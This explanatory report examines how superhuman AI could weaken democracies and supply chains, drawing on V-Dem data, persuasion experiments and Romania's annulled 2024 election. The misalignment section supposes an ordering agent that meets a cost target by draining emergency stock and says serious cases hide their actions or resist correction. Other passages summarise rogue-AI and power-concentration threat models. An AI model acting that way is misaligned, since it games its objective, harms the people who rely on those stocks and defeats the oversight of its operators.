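# How superhuman AI could destabilise democracies and disrupt supply chains

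## What democracies and supply chains depend on

Superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts, either at a given task or at most tasks. Some researchers fear that it could weaken democratic government. It could also disrupt critical supply chains, the linked firms, transport and computer systems that deliver essential goods such as food, fuel, medicine and computer chips. Each problem can worsen the other, because shortages turn voters against governments and a government in crisis is slow to relieve shortages. The severity of the danger depends on what democracies and supply chains normally rely on, and on which of those things AI could remove.

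### What keeps a democracy working

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, counts a country as an electoral democracy when its elections are free, fair and regular, all adults can vote, parties can form and compete, and the winners actually govern. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that check the executive, and laws that protect everyone's civil liberties equally. Democratic backsliding happens when officeholders gradually weaken elections, courts, the press or the legislature.

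Democratic institutions depend on a flow of information. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Citizens vote, complain, sue and protest. Institutions turn this input into decisions and explain them clearly enough that citizens can contest them next time. If any part of the loop breaks, elections can continue but mean little.

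Democracies depend on voters being able to form a judgment. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, phone calls in a synthetic imitation of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 people in the state and urged them to "save their vote" for November. It took investigators in several states to trace the calls, which had cost almost nothing to make. In a Carnegie Endowment survey of Californians in the summer of 2025, only 8 per cent were "very confident" that they could tell real content from fake online.

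Officials need to be able to hear voters. Writing a comment or filing an appeal takes time, and this unplanned limit keeps the number of submissions low enough for human staff to read. Activists needed no advanced tools to flood American election offices with records requests after the 2020 election, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. With AI, producing that many requests takes little effort.

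Democracies also depend on people being able to refuse orders. A leader who wants to ignore an election result or shut a parliament needs officers, soldiers and clerks to do it, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. This check exists only because the work needs people, so it would disappear wherever AI systems with singular loyalty replaced them. Such systems obey a single person or small group rather than the law or an institution.

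Citizens also have a slower kind of leverage, because the state needs their taxes, their labour and sometimes their military service, and has to offer something in return. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the state's revenue, a government might need its people about as little.

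V-Dem's scores for liberal democracy, which run from 0 to 1, began falling on average at least ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Weighted by population, the world average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and had fallen by 30 per cent by 2025, back to its 1978 level. The unweighted average, in which Timor-Leste counts for as much as India, peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has fallen by only 10 per cent, back to its 1995 level.

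Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. The world now has 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Most of the methods are old. Governments in 32 of the 44 declining countries censor the media, for example. In the United States, the measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the measures of elections held steady. Because the decline was already under way, anyone who blames AI for a democracy's troubles has to show what it added. Checking only whether the ballots were counted properly would miss most of the decline.

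### What keeps a supply chain working

Supply chains depend first on stocks, which keep goods available for a while when deliveries stop. Suppose a hospital uses 100 vials of a drug a day and keeps 500 in stock. It can go four days without deliveries and not run out, but an eight-day stoppage would leave it without the drug for three days. In general, if a disruption lasts *D* days and the stock covers *S* days, the shortage lasts *D* − *S* days, or there is no shortage if *S* is larger.

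With five days of stock, this formula gives one day of shortage for a six-day stoppage and seven days for a twelve-day stoppage. Doubling the stoppage makes the shortage seven times as long, so an attacker or software fault that slows repairs can do far more harm than one that only causes a breakdown.

Extra stock ties up money, fills warehouses and sometimes expires. Firms therefore keep little of it and time deliveries to arrive shortly before they are needed, which is cheaper in most weeks.

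A backup supplier is the other obvious protection, but it helps only if it has spare capacity and does not fail at the same time as the main one. If two drug makers buy the same ingredient from one factory, both can run short when that factory stops. Similarly, if every port in a region runs the same scheduling program, one bug can stop them all. These are correlated failures, in which many systems fail at once because they share the same software, model or supplier. In a cascade, by contrast, the failure starts in one place and spreads to the organisations that depend on it. For example, a power cut can stop the pumps at a fuel depot, which leaves lorries without fuel.

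Undamaged goods can also get stuck in a warehouse when the computers that track them go down. Hospitals have the same weakness. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. He adds that an AI system in infrastructure could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and still cause worse accidents, if many connected systems depend on it and its rare failures bring them all down together.

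Finally, supply chains depend on orders that roughly match real demand. A shopkeeper who fears a shortage orders double, the wholesaler mistakes this for real demand and orders even more, and the factory receives orders for far more than customers want. This is called the bullwhip effect: swings in orders grow as they pass from shops back to factories, which can empty shelves even when no machine has broken.

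All these weaknesses are worst at a chokepoint, which is a supplier, route or system that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give two established examples, the SWIFT network, which banks use to exchange payment messages, and the American-run GPS satellites. Whoever controls a chokepoint can coerce others by threatening to shut them out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that chokepoints are also forming in AI, in chips and the equipment that makes them, in the few cloud companies that run large models, and in the developers who decide what a model will do. A country that runs its ports or its benefits office on someone else's model has added a dependency, even if the model works perfectly. Downloadable models partly reduce this dependency, but running them still requires chips.

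### Where AI was already superhuman in late 2026

AI is superhuman at a growing number of tasks, though not at most. Several of the tasks it is superhuman at matter a good deal to elections and infrastructure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders. AI can also beat people at some kinds of prediction, such as which new businesses will succeed (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). Even before language models, software could find security flaws at a scale no person can match, and the strongest AI agents now carry out whole break-ins on simulated networks.

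The limits of current AI are just as relevant. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", published in August 2026 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents two case studies. Their *At a glance* lists it among several pieces on the limits of agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development, so soldiers can still refuse orders. AI also lags in physical work. It can plan a delivery very well, but somebody still has to unload the lorry. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls a Silicon Valley figure who pointed at a green field in 2017 and wrongly promised that robots would be building skyscrapers on it in eighteen months.

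### Misuse, misalignment and ordinary adoption

People often conflate different ways AI could cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts them by what is responsible for the harm.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. For example, a political party might fake a rival's voice, or a gang might lock a food distributor's computers. The AI may work as its makers designed it.

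Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues something other than what its operators intended. For example, an ordering agent told to cut storage costs could meet its target by running the emergency stock down to nothing. Its operators didn't want this and might not find out until the next storm. In more serious cases, the system also hides what it is doing or resists correction.

Ordinary adoption of AI can cause harm without misuse or malfunction, which Grey and Segerie call systemic risk. If a million citizens use AI to write sincere letters to the same agency, the agency can no longer read all its post. As employers automate one job at a time, the tax base shifts.

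The categories overlap, and Grey and Segerie note that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue fit none of them cleanly. The categories are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may hinder misuse, but it does nothing about the million polite letters.

### The case that AI threatens democracy

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, gave an early version of the worry in the *Journal of Democracy*. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) is mainly about "rogue AIs", powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the result. Bengio calls for an international network of laboratories to develop safe and defensive AI.

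Guzman Piedrahita and many co-authors, including Bengio, argue in a draft that AI could concentrate power even without a rogue system. In their account, citizens have historically had economic, ideological, military and political sources of power, partly independent of one another. When a small group captured one, people could use the others to resist, for example by striking against a captured parliament or holding mass protests against the rich men who had bought it. AI could weaken all four at once by replacing workers, shaping beliefs, reducing the need for soldiers and making surveillance cheap, which would leave citizens without the means to resist. Each step is plausible, but the simultaneous loss of all four is still a projection.

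Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion by considering many smaller harms. His polycrisis model starts from fairly modest assumptions: no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He also claims that the total could be catastrophic, meaning that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

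The argument depends mainly on the middle claim. Bales defends it by arguing that some harms make a society less able to deal with others, such as cyberattacks. Inequality causes unrest and weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can buy their way out of trouble have less reason to fix it, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

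*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Bales argues that these harms are plausible, not that they are likely, and he sets aside the ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence more than attack. He also grants that one harm can prevent others, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that averts later ones. Kasirzadeh relies on critical thresholds without specifying where they lie, which makes it hard to tell a society near a threshold from one going through a difficult decade.

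### The case that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something slower and more familiar. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which is hardly a way of calling it trivial. Their point is that a long road runs from a new capability to an effect on society. Someone must build a product, organisations must adopt it, and then workplaces, laws and habits must change around it. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the factories. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. (That figure is more than two years old and a weak guide to the present.)

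Slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. Companies with dangerous products lose customers and licences, as the self-driving company Cruise did. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, markets added new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move sharply. "AI as Normal Technology" favours such resilience, including backups and many separate defences, more than controls on the AI models themselves.

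In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor list democratic backsliding, concentration of power and the decline of the free press among the serious risks of AI. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a machine takeover. They see some similarity between their view and Kasirzadeh's, but doubt that the accumulated damage would be existential.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The contests over persuasion and new businesses are not exact tests of either prediction, but their results are some evidence against the essay's view. The essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large gap for anyone worried about coups.

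Slow adoption of AI protects a society only from harms that depend on adoption. An attacker needs AI to work only once, not every day as a hospital does. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, acknowledges that attackers need not wait for organisations to change, that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that resilience will not appear unless governments pay for it. It adds that the American government has mostly failed to do so.

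So both sides expect AI to put democracies under strain. They part over recovery: whether institutions repair themselves faster than the damage builds up.

### Four questions for each case

Evidence on that comes from particular episodes, and the same four questions make them comparable.

1. **How large was the harm?** A shift of opinion in an experiment, a cancelled election and a month of lost production are very different quantities, and the first does not automatically lead to the second.
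2. **How long did it last?** Stocks and public patience both run out, so a moderate disruption that drags on can do more damage than a severe one that ends in a day.
3. **What stopped it?** It may have been a court, a crowd, a soldier who would not fire, a backup copy or plain luck. If recovery came from institutions doing their jobs, that favours Narayanan and Kapoor. If it came from luck, or left the country less able to cope with the next shock, Bales and Kasirzadeh have the better of it.
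4. **What would superhuman AI change?** This calls for judgment, since most of the episodes involved weaker AI or none. The useful approach is to take whatever stopped the harm and ask whether AI that outperforms human experts at the relevant task would get round it, speed the damage past it, or make it stronger.

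## Experiments in which AI out-persuaded expert humans

Some of the best evidence that AI is superhuman at a politically useful task comes from experiments on persuasion. These experiments did not decide any elections, so any harm is still potential. Unlike in a real campaign, researchers choose at random who hears an argument, so they can measure its effect.

Most of these experiments use the same measure. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. The persuasion effect is the average difference in agreement between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. If the persuasion group ends at an average of 58 and a similar control group ends at 50, the effect is 8 points. That could mean everyone moved by 8 points, or that a few people changed their minds completely and the rest didn't move.

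### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and then had a text conversation, usually for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for it. The partner was randomly assigned to be either a human or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. The control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

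The researchers sought out people who could out-persuade the AI. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 amateurs and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them pick the policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

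| Human persuaders | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. (The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the coaching experiment alone, where it scored nearly 14.)

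After losing to the AI, the debaters spent about eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader, to check whether any individual matched the AI. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

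### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, that comes to roughly 1,900 words from the AI and fewer than 300 from a coached debater.

More words left room for more checkable claims, and the AI made about 37 per conversation. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 20 claims to 40 brought the same gain as going from 5 to 10. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer detected a difference in persuasiveness between the AI and human persuaders.

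A correlation like this could be misleading, so the researchers also limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and made it wait about as long before replying. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. Participants rated the restricted AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it, but only about 7 points lower for how well it understood them.

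The AI was superhuman at persuading people in text, but word for word it was no better than a well-prepared champion. It won because it could produce far more relevant material than any person can type. There is no sign here that it found an irresistible form of words, so its power is less mysterious than "superhuman persuasion" sounds. The advantage is still real, because a campaign has no reason to slow the AI down. Even when slowed down, the AI matched people who had prepared for weeks, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of it.

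The handicap changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Later work suggests that volume alone doesn't explain AI's persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI argue with Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to be brief, it wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, no worse than in the standard conversation. The brief version still wrote 588 words per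 conversation, far more than the debaters did, so this result and the debate result could both be right if extra facts stop helping at some point. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss of persuasiveness from brevity.

Facts seem to matter a great deal in persuasion, but telling a model to supply more of them doesn't always make it more convincing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that telling a model to argue with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. With GPT-4.1, a plain instruction to persuade raised the share of people taking the model's side by 17.1 percentage points, while the instruction to use information raised it by 12.7.

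### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

The information instruction came from an earlier, much larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training, instructions and the information they had about each person, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

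Telling the model about a participant's views and background made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. This should reassure people who feared that AI would persuade mainly by exploiting private data, but it also means that protecting the data would do little to limit AI's persuasiveness.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Instructions and further training could have a larger effect. Asking a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Asking it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than the simple request did.

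The most effective form of further training used a second model as a judge. The researchers trained it on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and the system sent the one that the judge scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, and the safeguards that large companies build into their own products would not stop them.

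In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all the claims were rated accurate, but the share fell where persuasiveness rose. With the information instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they started out opposed. About 30 per cent of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate, roughly double the usual rate.

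The falsehoods were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

In the contest with the debaters, there was almost no relationship between how much a persuader got wrong and how strongly participants felt it had lied to them. Participants felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the truthfulness of AI persuasion depends mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

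### Conversations about real candidates

People's views on policy proposals are easier to shift than their loyalties. A study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested AI persuasion about real candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

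The American effects were much smaller than those for policies. Waldron reports that about two months before the election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. An AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opponents was about 10 points. Americans may have shifted less because most had made up their minds about Trump long before.

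*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a similar test in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced a shift of more than 10 points. This suggests that AI is most dangerous, or most useful, where voters have given the question little thought. Local races and referendums fit that description better than presidential elections.

Again, the AI seemed to persuade mostly through facts. It was more persuasive when it discussed policy than personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to stay factual. A party that relied on such a system could therefore spread more falsehoods than its rival without anyone intending it.

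### Getting people to act

Indicating agreement on a sliding scale takes little effort, and most people who change their minds about a policy never act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

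A conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. The researchers found that these effects were similar to or larger than those in other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing.

More surprisingly, the methods that changed minds best were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These figures compare methods rather than individuals, so they do not show that the people who signed had kept their old opinions. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could also have gone undetected.

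Other evidence from the same experiments supports the same conclusion, though. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix techniques, such as helping people plan when to act, had an effect of 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Elections depend on turnout as well as opinion, so an AI could affect a result by getting sympathisers to vote, without changing anyone's mind.

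Hackenburg and colleagues applied this lesson in the last of their contests with human experts. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, competed with an AI to raise money for the same charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers were used to working in person, and the bonus was a small windfall, so the result is weak evidence about requests for £20 a month.

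### How long the effects lasted

Most of the change wore off within a month. In the *Levers* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the study of real candidates, about a third remained.

The longest follow-up came in September 2026, when the researchers returned to the people who had faced the debaters, canvassers and AI. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

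The remaining 1.9 points are evidence against the common objection that people in experiments just give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this kind of politeness would be unlikely to last for months. Because the effect decays, a conversation the week before polling day could matter a great deal, while one the previous spring would have little effect unless something reinforced it. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and this may be the most important gap in the research.

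### From a paid survey to an electorate

The participants were paid for their attention, but a campaign would have to get strangers to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with an AI, which most people would rather not do. Ben Tappin, who worked on all three Hackenburg studies, similarly argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on how convincing it is.

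If a campaign persuaded one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, and each moved by 12.9 points, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.6 points. By the September follow-up, the gain would have shrunk to about 0.1 points. That could still decide a very close race, but it would not amount to controlling public opinion. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. The weak visible effect of AI in the 2026 American campaign fits their view.

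A campaign might avoid the problem by sending single messages, which take less effort from people but still have to be read. The evidence on how much persuasive effect it would lose is mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle and colleagues found effects of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear benefit from conversation over one generic message. The *Levers* study found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and Costello and colleagues found that one tailored message kept about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

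The experiments also ran in text, where a fast writer has the greatest advantage. People talk faster than they type, and voters can see a doorstep canvasser's face and sometimes live in the same neighbourhood. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in person, and that friends may persuade each other in ways that strangers can't. But they point out that a lot of politics already happens in text. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and parties in India and Brazil campaign heavily on WhatsApp.

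No one argued the other side in these experiments either. In an election, a voter who hears 37 claims for a policy may hear 37 against it the next day. *This House Debates AI* (2026) comes closer to this by putting a language model in Oxford-style debates against human experts. Raters judged the model the winner in 51.2 per cent of its debates, and it ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It was competitive, but it did not dominate as the AI did in private conversations. Winning a debate is not the same as changing someone's mind, so this is only weak evidence that an opponent reduces the AI's advantage.

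The fairest comparison may be with the persuasion campaigns already use, which has modest effects. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a human advocate in a video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation with the AI lasted seven turns. The comparison shows what AI can do with a willing listener, but it provides little evidence about which method is a better use of a campaign's money.

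Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the best replication so far, also tested a defence. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about issues on which the *Levers* study had found large effects. The chatbot moved them by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the content came from AI. The notice failed because at least 98 per cent of participants knew they were talking to AI anyway. But when the researchers also revealed the chatbot's aim and its instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

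Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. This is roughly the notice that made no difference. Also requiring providers to disclose the AI's purpose looks far more promising. But this would mostly restrain campaigns that obey the law, and people may stop noticing the warning after seeing it repeatedly.

These obstacles are smaller for the companies that make AI. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they come back without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to it, because the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. A slight bias in a chatbot that someone uses every day could overcome the problems of limited reach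 and fading effects, though no experiment has yet measured how much it would sway an electorate.

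## Two elections: Romania in 2024 and the United States in 2026

Researchers can pay people to listen to an AI, but a real campaign has to find its own audience. In Romania in 2024, a court cancelled a presidential election because of a campaign that had reached an enormous audience, mostly with older methods. In the United States in 2026, campaigns and foreign governments used far more AI, with no visible effect on the result.

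### Romania's unexpected winner

Romania holds a runoff between the top two presidential candidates if nobody wins a majority. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent sympathetic to Russia, came first with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Polls had put him below 1 per cent at the start of the month, at 6.2 per cent mid-month and at 10.6 per cent just before the election. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European centrist, came second with 19.17 per cent. She finished only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, according to the chronology *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026).

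The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, found no fraud that would have changed the order of the candidates, and confirmed the result on 2 December. The state telecommunications service found no unauthorised changes to the election data. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports on Georgescu's campaign, and two days later the court annulled the whole election. The runoff was due that Sunday, and Romanians abroad had already cast as many as 37,000 votes, according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024).

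### How the campaign worked

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the main declassified document on TikTok, describes a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. On Telegram, organisers gave volunteers ready-made videos, hashtags and emoji, and explained how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, but a cryptocurrency trader, Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who were promoting him, and a South African agency offered influencers €1,000 to share a video.

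A rival party accidentally paid for some of Georgescu's publicity. As Kroet (2024) reports in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, an agency working for the National Liberal Party hired about 130 influencers to describe the qualities of a good president. Their videos got 2.4 million views, and some of the influencers wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. The agency says someone changed its hashtags without its knowledge, and the platform that distributed the work denies promoting any candidate.

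The figure of 25,000 accounts is uncertain. On 6 December TikTok (2024) said it had found only one network mainly devoted to Georgescu, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. It later removed a network of 27,217 accounts, but that network mostly promoted AUR, a different nationalist party, and Georgescu to a lesser extent. TikTok could not establish who had paid a seller of fake engagement to run it. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, a report by American lawmakers quotes TikTok as having found no evidence of the 25,000-account network.

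The accounts in the larger network had only about three followers each, but they posted comments rather than videos, and a comment under a popular video can reach people who have never heard of the account behind it. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that Romanian prosecutors attribute more than 2.1 million pro-Georgescu comments to over 20,000 fake accounts. Such activity aims to create synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. It is also cheap, as Šlerka's colleagues showed when they bought a thousand likes for a cat video for less than three euros.

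But many of Georgescu's supporters were real. TikTok told the Romanian authorities about 1,183 accounts that had used one of the hashtags promoting him in every video they posted. Only 76 existed solely to promote him, and the rest belonged to real people who had volunteered.

AI seems to have played a fairly small part. The court referred to the improper use of AI, but the intelligence service's note does not mention it. The note describes payments, volunteers, influencers and attempts to exploit TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is a form of AI but did not belong to the campaign. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that AI-made messages had helped to stir up tension online, but not how many there were, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Romania is therefore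 a case of social media manipulation and a poor example of what superhuman AI can do to an election.

### Whether the manipulation changed votes

The campaign's timing is the best evidence that it mattered. Georgescu's TikTok following grew from about 20,000 to more than 540,000 in November, and his videos gained 52 million views in a single week, in a country where TikTok has about 8 million users. In a survey of Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, 73 per cent said they had often or very often seen content about him, and he was the most popular candidate among those who voted. Andrei Curararu, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2024), thought TikTok had been decisive.

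But people also look up a candidate they have already started to like, so the views could be partly a result of Georgescu's rise. The main hashtags about him had 1.4 billion views by the end of November. They gained another 1.7 billion in the seven weeks after the annulment, when the election was over and news programmes were covering him heavily.

An outsider could draw on widespread anger at politicians. In a 2024 poll, up to 90 per cent of young Romanians called politicians dishonest. In Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, Septimius Parvu of the think tank Expert Forum argues that many people were voting against the governing parties more than for Georgescu, but says it remains unclear why he was the one to benefit. Old grievances can explain why an outsider did well, but not why Georgescu's support quadrupled in about a week.

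Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. Roughly one in six of Georgescu's voters would have had to stay at home for him to miss the runoff. Šlerka points out that neither the court nor the intelligence service tried to estimate how many votes the unlawful part of the campaign had brought him. The number could have been more than 350,000 or far fewer.

The rerun gives another reason not to infer votes from TikTok engagement. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found that suspicious accounts linked to the AUR leader, George Simion, drew about four times the average engagement of those linked to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest. Dan still beat Simion in the May 2025 runoff, with 53.8 per cent of the vote. Some of the engagement may also have been fake.

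### The annulment as a defence and as a harm

The court annulled the election without needing to show that votes had changed. As Dobrescu (2025) explains in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President of Romania in 2024*, it found that one candidate had broken the rules on labelling and financing campaign material, gained an unfair advantage on social media, and left voters misinformed. There is a serious argument for acting on such grounds. Campaign law protects very little if a candidate can break it and keep the benefit unless someone counts the votes gained, because nobody can count them exactly. The court also gave voters another election after a delay of a little over five months, and observers described the voting as calm and professional.

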